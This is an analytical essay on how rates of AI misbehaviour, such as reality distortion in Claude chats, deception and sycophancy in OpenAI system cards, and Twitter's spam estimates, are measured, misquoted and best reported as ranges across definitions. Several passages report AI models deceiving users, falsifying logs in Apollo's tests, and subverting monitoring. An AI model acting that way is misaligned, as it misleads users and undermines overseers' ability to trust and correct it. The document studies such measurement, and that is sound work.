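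OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania. Patient Safety Learning's *ChatGPT shares data on how many users exhibit psychosis or suicidal thoughts* and Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) both wrongly included suicidal thoughts in that figure. Health Tech World also reported 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent, which contradicts its first claim because people planning suicide can't outnumber people with suicidal thoughts. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, printed 0.7% instead of 0.07%, next to a headcount of about 600,000 that fits only the smaller figure.

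Some reports repeated OpenAI's warnings that these conversations are hard to detect and that the analysis was preliminary. A range would have been harder to leave out than those warnings, because anyone converting it into a number of people would have gotten two numbers.

### Severe reality distortion in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to learn how often an assistant might distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A transcript rarely shows whether that happened, so they rated the *potential* for it in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs, or "reality distortion", in 0.076% of conversations.

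This study disclosed much more than OpenAI's post did. The researchers published the judge model's full instructions, tests of its accuracy, and error bars. Anthropic, whose researchers led the work, also gave approximate rates for each level in its summary, so readers can see how the rate would change with a different threshold.

| Potential for reality distortion | Conversations at this level | Conversations at this level or worse |
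|---|---:|---:|
| Severe | 1 in 1,300 | 0.08% |
| Moderate | 1 in 245 | 0.48% |
| Mild | 1 in 60 | 2.2% |

The line between moderate and severe is open to dispute. In the instructions' examples, repeatedly supporting a cancer patient who wants to replace chemotherapy with coffee enemas and vitamin C is moderate, while praising someone's scheme to bet their life savings on predicting Bitcoin from the phases of the moon is severe. Many careful reviewers would consider the cancer advice at least as bad. Anthropic's summary calls it severe when Claude confirms a person's self-diagnosis without caveats, but the instructions give overconfident support for a self-diagnosis of ADHD as an example of moderate.

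The error bars leave all of this out. They are 95% intervals for sampling error, and with about 1,140 severe cases they run from roughly 0.072% to 0.080%. Even the screening step could move the rate further than that. A cheaper model first removed conversations that looked irrelevant, leaving 110,233 for Claude Opus 4.5 to rate. In a test on conversations that users had submitted as feedback, it wrongly removed 11.7% of those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. If it lost severe reality distortion at the same rate, the corrected figure would be 0.086%, which is outside the interval. (It may have lost fewer, since it tended to keep the more serious conversations.)

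To check the judge, Opus 4.5, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for kinds of distortion and four for circumstances that may make distortion worse, such as a user's vulnerability. Opus 4.5 matched 260 of the 350 ratings exactly (74.3%) and came within one level on 337 (96.3%). The paper's main text reports the second figure, as over 95%, and describes the agreement as high.

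As with the FIGS benchmark, two raters can agree within one level and still disagree about the cutoff that sets the rate, which here is the line between moderate and severe. Suppose Opus 4.5's ratings were always within one level of the person's. The person might still choose moderate for every conversation that Opus 4.5 rated severe, which would make the severe rate zero. Or the person might choose severe for every conversation that Opus 4.5 rated either moderate or severe, which would make the rate 0.48%.

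The exact matches make those extremes unlikely but don't establish the rate precisely, because they cover all seven scales and all four levels, and only 50 of the ratings concern reality distortion. Moderate conversations outnumber severe ones by about five to one. If the judge wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate ones as severe, those errors would make up about half of the published 0.076%. The researchers sensibly included extra severe cases in the test, since such cases are rare, but as a result the overall match rate doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

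Because only one person supplied the gold labels, the test also can't separate the judge's mistakes from contested items. If Opus 4.5 rated the cancer conversation severe, the test would count that as an error, even though a second person might have given the same rating. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the method relies on automated assessment of "inherently subjective phenomena".

### From 0.076% to 76,000 conversations a day

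Sharma, McCain and colleagues illustrated what a small rate means at scale by imagining a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion. This estimate is as uncertain as the rate. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 72,000 to 80,000, and counting moderate cases as well would raise the estimate to about 480,000. The estimate also assumes that people use the imagined chatbot as they use Claude, where around 40% of conversations involve software development and almost none of those raise the concern. A chatbot with fewer programmers and more people seeking relationship advice would probably have a higher rate.

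The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* omitted the assumption about volume. It mentioned ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and then said the measured rates would mean about 76,000 such conversations per day, which made a hypothetical calculation look like an estimate for ChatGPT.

Illingworth (2026), in *The AI You Like Most Is the One Taking Over Your Decisions*, applied another of the study's rates to those 800 million users. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, and Illingworth concluded that this meant more than two and a half million people every week. But the rate is a share of conversations, and one person in crisis may have twenty in a week. People who have more conversations are also more likely to be counted at least once. Illingworth also reported "greater than 95% agreement" with human labels, but didn't mention that this figure counted ratings one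 level apart as agreement.

BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reported signs of reality distortion in 1 in 1,300 chats, leaving out the words "severe" and "potential". The study separately found evidence that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. The researchers consider this a likely lower bound because people seldom return to tell the assistant what happened.

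beSpacific's *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?* quotes an Ars Technica article that introduced the study as an attempt to find out how often users are "being manipulated". Anthropic had written that users were not being passively manipulated and usually asked for the advice themselves. The study didn't measure manipulation under any definition, though someone could reasonably argue that eagerly confirming a person's delusions is a kind of manipulation.

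### Deception and sycophancy in system cards

The GPT-5 system card reports deception rates of 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking, based on a judge model that monitored each model's written reasoning. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This definition doesn't require the model to plan to mislead or the user to believe the reply, so it differs from both the intent-based and the effect-based definitions that researchers use.

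OpenAI also published the monitor's accuracy on an internal test set, where 81% of the replies it flagged were deceptive (its *precision*) and it caught 84% of the deceptive replies (its *recall*). The 81% may not apply to real traffic, because precision depends on how common deception is among the replies being checked. If half the test conversations had been deceptive, the monitor would have wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. It flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's replies in traffic, so its false-alarm rate there must have been far lower.

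The rate in traffic therefore depends on a false-alarm rate that OpenAI didn't publish. The table applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 84%.

| Honest replies wrongly flagged | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

If the monitor was about equally accurate on both models, gpt-5-thinking deceived less often in every row. The size of the improvement is much less certain, since the reduction ranges from 56% to 96%.

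OpenAI also broke the rate down by type of deception. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 on only one type, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI noted that in many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite. A reviewer could call such cases disobedience, or even good judgment, rather than deception.

In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI later added two behaviors to its list of deceptive behaviors: asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid citations. Asking for unnecessary confirmation misrepresents something only if the model is pretending to need an answer. Any total that included the new behaviors would not be comparable with the earlier 2.1%.

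When AEI, an American think tank, repeated OpenAI's deception rates, it wrote that o3 "had deceptive reasoning" in about 4.8% of responses. OpenAI had said only that its monitor flagged these responses, and its definition of deception concerns the reply that the user sees. AEI did print the monitor's precision and recall right after the rates, which showed readers that the monitor makes mistakes.

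The same system card is less informative about sycophancy. OpenAI reported that its prevalence fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users when gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o in early tests on real traffic. It gave no starting rate, so sycophancy among free users could have fallen from 10% to 3.1% of replies or from 0.1% to 0.031%. In a separate test, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, but these scores measure the level of sycophancy, not the percentage of replies that were sycophantic. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the tests scored replies in a similar way, the model was trained on the same definition used to test it, and the improvement might be smaller under another definition.

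The card for GPT-5.6 from July 2026 shows more of the uncertainty. OpenAI estimated how often the model would misbehave by having it write new replies in real conversations, a method that Williams and colleagues developed. The card gave rates per 100,000 and reported that the method's estimates for the previous model were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 100 might appear as 67 or 150. It also said that the new rates were not fully comparable with those in the previous card because the method had changed. These disclosures cover errors in the simulation, but not how the rates would change under a different definition of, say, concealed uncertainty.

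The simulation in that card predicted an increase in fabricated facts, which OpenAI didn't consider especially worrying, partly because the judge for that category has low precision. That reassurance is weaker than it looks, because false alarms can hide a real increase as well as create an apparent one. If 8 out of 10 flags were false alarms and false alarms stayed at 8, a rise to 12 flags would mean that real cases had doubled from 2 to 4.

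OpenAI's severity scale for coding agents combines two ideas of misbehavior. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4, the highest, applies only if the action is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has seen no level 4 behavior from GPT-5.6 outside artificial tests. Because the definitions are published, readers can see that this result doesn't rule out serious damage, such as data loss caused by an agent with no such plan.

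OpenAI has also corrected or explained disputed labels in public. In the card for GPT-5.5, it traced one test score to requests to translate disallowed content, and noted that such requests don't violate its policies. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI changed both the name and the substance of a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. It recorded the change in the card's dated change log, so anyone who quotes the section can check which version they are using.

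Outside auditors usually test models in situations they have built themselves. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 acted deceptively in 3.4% of runs of a test about falsifying logs when its instructions stated a goal mildly, and in 21% when they added that nothing else mattered. Neither figure estimates how often GPT-5 deceives its users. Apollo Research published both, which made it harder to quote either one as the model's deception rate.

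### Twitter's quarrel over spam accounts

Social media companies had similar disputes before AI developers did. In its annual report for 2021, Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", roughly the people who logged in each day and could see advertisements. It acknowledged using significant judgment to reach the figure. In April 2022, Elon Musk agreed to buy the company for about $44 billion, and a few weeks later he said the deal was on hold because of doubts about the 5% figure.

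Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief executive, said that several people reviewed each account in a random sample of thousands. The reviewers applied Twitter's own spam rules and used private information, such as phone numbers and IP addresses, so outsiders couldn't repeat the review. Musk's lawyers later used Botometer, a public tool that looks for signs of automation, and argued that about a third of visible accounts were false or spam.

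The two sides were measuring different things. Twitter's denominator was its count of users, from which it had already removed known spam accounts, while the other side's was "visible accounts." Automation isn't the same as spam either, since a bot can harmlessly post weather forecasts and a person can be paid to post fake reviews. Twitter pointed out that Botometer had once rated Musk's own account as a likely bot.

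Twitter's figure of "fewer than 5%" was at least an upper limit rather than a falsely precise value. But Twitter hadn't published how often its reviewers agreed or what the rate would be under a broader definition of spam, so Musk could dispute the figure and nobody outside the company could check it. The sale went through in October 2022, before a court had ruled on Twitter's figure or Musk's.

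## Presenting disputed rates so that they are not misread

Publishing a range instead of a single rate seems unlikely to make a developer look incompetent, as long as the developer states the uncertainty in numbers and not as a vague warning. Psychologists have tested this with ordinary statistics.

### Ranges, caveats and trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing one number, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some read only the estimate. Others also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a caveat that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the number and the writers of the report.

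| Text | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The caveat lowered trust in the number by about one point, or 0.75 standard deviations (*d* = 0.75). The range lowered it by 0.2 points, which could have been chance. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, they found that a range reduced trust in the number slightly (*d* = 0.15) and a caveat reduced it much more (*d* = 0.55). The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

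In one experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News story saw one of three versions, in which unemployment had risen to 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range considered the figure a little less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The word "estimated" alone made no clear difference to how uncertain the figure seemed, so it is a poor substitute for a range.

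*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. The estimate was that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 with COVID-19 needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. On a seven-point scale, the range lowered the number's perceived trustworthiness by 0.15 points and the caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat lowered trust in the source. In a British follow-up, a range had no clear effect on trust, but people who read it also didn't see the number as more uncertain than other participants did. A range may therefore preserve trust partly because some readers barely notice it.

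The wider evidence is similar but not entirely consistent. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. In a Norwegian trial described in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, however, a margin of error combined with plain language made health information seem less trustworthy. An American trial found a much smaller reduction, which could have been due to chance.

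### What readers picture inside a range

People can trust a range and still misunderstand it. In *At Home on the Range*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) studied which values people consider likely when they see only the two ends. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants could answer that all values in the range were equally likely, that the middle was more likely, or that the ends were. They split fairly evenly between the first two answers, and a small percentage chose the ends.

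Dieckmann and colleagues found that adding a best estimate to a range led more people to judge the middle values more likely. People who were better with numbers also did this more often. But in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, highly numerate participants were more prone to treat the values as about equally likely, so people who are good with numbers don't reliably read a range the same way.

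Some people who are shown a range take one end of it as the correct value. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early experiment by Johnson and Slovic on the risk of cancer from a chemical in drinking water. Respondents read that the most likely risk was 1 in a million, but that the true risk could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half of them thought the highest number was the correct one.

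*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found that people's wishes also affect how they read a range. Someone who distrusts an AI company may therefore read "0.4% to 10%" as 10%, while an admirer may read it as close to zero. This effect was smaller when a graph showed how likely each value was. Such a graph can't be drawn when the range comes from different definitions of misbehavior, because the definitions don't have likelihoods.

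People who have to choose one value from a range often take the midpoint. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, reanalyzed a survey in which participants in 24 countries gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability climate scientists meant by words such as "likely". About three quarters of the best estimates were within five percentage points of the middle of the participant's own range.

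### From sampling error to disputed definitions

These findings apply only partly to disputed definitions. In the unemployment experiments, the range showed how far off an estimate of a single number might be, whereas a range of rates from different definitions has no single number to estimate.

A best estimate is useful in a sampling range because values near it are more plausible. It is misleading in a range that comes from different definitions of misbehavior. Suppose a report gives "3%, range 0.4% to 10%", where 10% is the rate under the broadest definition. Many readers will assume that the rate is probably near 3% and that 10% is very unlikely. Readers who take the midpoint will get 5.2%, which may not be the rate under any definition.

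Leaving out the central number can also reduce trust. In another experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The range didn't clearly reduce trust when it followed the estimate, but when people saw only the range, trust in the number fell by about a third of a standard deviation.

A report can avoid both problems by giving the definition behind each end of the range, as in "10% if lengthy comfort counts". Researchers may not have tested this format. In 2015, Smithson knew of no study that had given people separate possible values, such as "either 0.2 or 0.5", instead of a continuous range. A developer should therefore try its wording on a few dozen people and ask them what they think the numbers mean.

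The reassuring results about trust may not carry over fully either, because a dispute about definitions can look like disagreement among experts. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Most of the harm to credibility and belief came from texts that portrayed disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence. Gustafson and Rice reported no harm from numeric ranges and probabilities, although their table lists one study in which these lowered perceived expertise.

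More recent work makes the contrast less clear. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that disagreement and numeric uncertainty both made attitudes slightly less favorable (*d* = 0.12 and 0.15), and that neither affected credibility. The effect of disagreement may also depend on the subject. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) compared several kinds of uncertainty and found that disagreement had some negative effects for climate change but none for food labels or dangerous machinery.

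A dispute about definitions should be easier to accept than one about facts, because both sides can agree on every number in the table. A report can help by stating the disputed definition, as in "The rate depends on whether lengthy comfort counts as sycophancy," so that readers know what they would have to decide. If it says "Experts disagree about how often the assistant is sycophantic," readers may infer that somebody has measured badly.

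### A report for the worked sample

The invented sample of 10,000 conversations had 40 that every reader flagged, 960 that some readers flagged, and 9,000 that nobody flagged. Suppose that the 40 replies affirm a false statement, and that the disputed ones consist of:

- 60 replies that endorse a reckless plan.
- 200 replies that leave a user's mistake uncorrected.
- 700 replies that correct a mistake, but only after comforting the user at length.

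Suppose also that the panel's readers hold four nested definitions, in the same shares as before. A headline sentence could then read:

> The assistant endorsed a user's mistake or left it uncorrected in about 3% of conversations. The sycophancy rate is 0.4% if reviewers count only affirming false statements, and 10% if they also count lengthy comfort before a correction.

The sentence would appear with a small table. The table's sampling intervals are calculated by treating the 10,000 conversations as a random sample of a larger body of traffic.

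| What counts as sycophancy | Rate | 95% sampling interval | Readers who hold this definition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Affirming a false statement | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% | 10% |
| Also endorsing a reckless plan | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 30% |
| **Also leaving a mistake uncorrected (main definition)** | **3.0%** | **2.7% to 3.3%** | **30%** |
| Also comforting at length before correcting | 10.0% | 9.4% to 10.6% | 30% |

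Reporting only "3.0%" would be correct under the main definition, but 70% of the readers would have arrived at a different rate. It would also suggest that the assistant wrote 300 bad replies and 9,700 good ones, although the readers agree on only 40 bad replies and 9,000 good ones.

The definition belongs in the same sentence as the number because people often quote that sentence without the rest of the report, as happened with OpenAI's figures on distressed users. Someone who reads only that "3% of replies were sycophantic" will use their own definition of sycophancy.

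The developer should choose the main definition and publish it, with a date, before anyone calculates a rate. Suppose the next version of the assistant has rates of 0.5%, 1.1%, 3.2% and 7.0% under the four definitions, and three of the four have risen. A developer that could choose its definition afterward might use the one whose rate fell and announce that sycophancy had fallen by 30%.

Without the other rows, a reader could easily mistake "2.7% to 3.3%" for the whole uncertainty. The table keeps the sampling intervals separate from the definitions because a combined range of 0.3% to 10.6% would make it seem that labeling more conversations could narrow it substantially, when nearly all of its width comes from differences between the definitions.

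The report should also give the share of contested items, here 9.6%, so that nobody assumes every case is clear. It should include the number of readers per conversation, since a small team misses many of the disputes. A label such as "highly contested" can accompany these figures but shouldn't replace them. *Making sense of uncertainty* (Dieckmann, 2012) reports that such labels helped people grasp the general idea of uncertainty but also led some to give it too much weight.

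A few examples of disputed cases will probably help readers more than another paragraph of definition. Without them, one reader will picture an assistant that encourages delusions, and another will picture one that is merely polite. The developer should draw the examples at random from each disputed group, because if it picked them itself, it could easily choose ones that make the dispute look silly. It can rewrite the examples to protect users' privacy, as long as an outsider checks that the rewriting hasn't made them milder.

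If a report doesn't say who labeled the replies, people may also assume that ordinary users did, when the labels came from the developer's staff or from a judge model following the developer's instructions.

Rounding the headline rate to "about 3%" avoids implying that the first decimal place stays the same under different definitions of misbehavior. The table should still keep the decimal, because 3.4% and 2.6% both round to 3%, and a reader comparing two versions would miss the difference.

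Finally, the developer can release a file with one row per conversation, showing each reader's answers to the simple questions about the reply but not the conversation itself. A critic who thinks that endorsing reckless plans is a separate problem from sycophancy could then remove those 60 replies from the main definition and get 2.4%. Releasing the file stops people from treating the four listed definitions as the only possible ones. An auditor would still need access to a random sample of the conversations to check the labels.

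### One number or a range

There are good reasons to publish a single number. It helps whoever has to decide whether to release a model, and it makes it clear whether a company has kept a promise. If a developer promises to keep sycophancy below 5% and then reports "0.4% to 10%", it can claim success while its critics claim failure. A single number is also easier to follow from year to year.

The argument against reporting a single rate is that it hides a choice about what to count as misbehavior, which many people would have made differently. Manski calls policy analysis that leaves out the limits of knowledge "incredible certitude", a phrase that appears in the National Academy of Sciences' *Communicating Uncertainty* (2018). His criticism applies well to a misbehavior rate reported alone, because a precise figure discourages people from asking what the developer counted.

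People will quote whichever end of a range suits them, which is the usual objection to ranges. A developer could advertise 0.4% and a critic could denounce 10%, and both would be quoting accurately. But a single number doesn't prevent this. Twitter reported one spam rate, and Musk's lawyers produced a much higher one by counting something else. When both figures come from one table, a journalist can at least see that the two sides disagree about whether lengthy comfort counts as misbehavior, not about the facts.

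Reporting a main rate with the alternatives beside it keeps most of the advantages of reporting one rate and of reporting several. The company makes its promises in terms of the main rate, so people can tell if it breaks them. They can also use the other rows to see how much the choice of definition helped or hurt the company. Many people will still leave out the alternatives, but if they repeat the definition along with the main rate of 3%, what they say about the assistant will be true.

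### Reporting against a limit

When a decision depends on a limit, a report can state whether the rate exceeds that limit under all, some or none of the listed definitions. For the worked sample and a limit of 5%, the statement would read "the rate exceeds 5% only if lengthy comfort counts as sycophancy".

A one-sentence summary of whether the rate is within the limit under each definition is short and difficult to quote selectively. It should name the definition that changes the answer rather than say "one definition out of four", which sounds like a 25% chance. The summary doesn't show how far the rate is from the limit, so the table of rates should stay nearby.

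A more serious problem is that one limit rarely suits every definition. Endorsing reckless plans is much worse than being too comforting, so a sensible developer might tolerate lengthy comfort fairly often but reckless endorsements hardly ever. Suppose it sets a limit of 0.5% for replies that affirm a false statement or endorse a reckless plan, and 15% for the broadest definition. The assistant then fails on the narrower definition, at 1.0%, and passes on the broadest, at 10%. A uniform limit of 5% would reverse both results. Whoever sets a limit should therefore name the definition it applies to.

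The developer also needs to decide in advance what to do if the rate exceeds the limit under some definitions but not others. It seems reasonable to delay a release decision until someone has judged whether the definitions under which the rate is too high matter for the product. Anyone who wants to publicly accuse a company of exceeding a limit should probably wait until the rate exceeds it under every definition, or name the definition they are using.

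### Who chooses the definitions

Developers know their products and can see from their logs which mistakes users make. But they benefit from low rates, and they can train a model on the same definition they use to test it. An outside auditor has no product to sell, but may depend on the developer for payment or access, may attract more attention with alarming results, and may not know how people use the product.

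In an experiment in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people had less trust in a scientist who disputed a claim if the scientist had a conflict of interest (*d* = 0.40), and much less if the scientist's expertise was in an unrelated field (*d* = 0.93). This suggests, indirectly, that independence alone won't convince the public if an auditor knows little about the subject. The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show whose definitions are better.

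An outside group could consult the developer and users, then choose the main definition of misbehavior before labeling starts. The developer could add other definitions if it gives reasons, but could not remove any.

Comparing companies requires a shared definition, which a standards body or government agency could supply, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for unemployment. But developers might train their models to do well on that definition, and the official rate could then fall while kinds of sycophancy it leaves out become more common. Keeping the other rows in the table would help people notice this.

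Developers probably do better to describe the dispute themselves than to leave that to critics. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research. The students rated scientists as more trustworthy when the scientists acknowledged the limitations of their own study, and rated their expertise no lower. Those limitations concerned evidence, not definitions, so the result may not fully apply to disputes over what counts as misbehavior.

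### What current rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explicitly asks companies to explain the uncertainty in one kind of estimate. Companies that sign its safety chapter must estimate when they will have models that exceed the highest level of systemic risk their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify the estimate, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". These estimates are forecasts, so the requirement doesn't cover rates of deception or sycophancy in current use.

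The code also requires signatories to reassess their safety framework if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it, such as a material change in a model's "capabilities and/or propensities" that alters the risk. A misbehavior rate is evidence about a propensity. If a developer narrows its definition of misbehavior without disclosing the change, the rate may stay flat while the behavior becomes more common, and nobody will see a reason to reassess. The code already requires a dated changelog that gives reasons for updates to the framework, and developers could keep a similar one for their definitions.

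Signing the code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission will begin enforcing on August 2, 2026.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't list error bars, ranges or rival definitions among the required contents. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These rules therefore don't cover an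 ordinary sycophancy rate, even a misleading one.

The law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. One kind of incident is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit the behavior and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law's list of definitions doesn't cover what makes a technique deceptive, so a developer that requires evidence of intent could report fewer incidents than one that looks only at effects, even if their models behave identically. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and any count of deceptive ones will depend on which definition each developer used.
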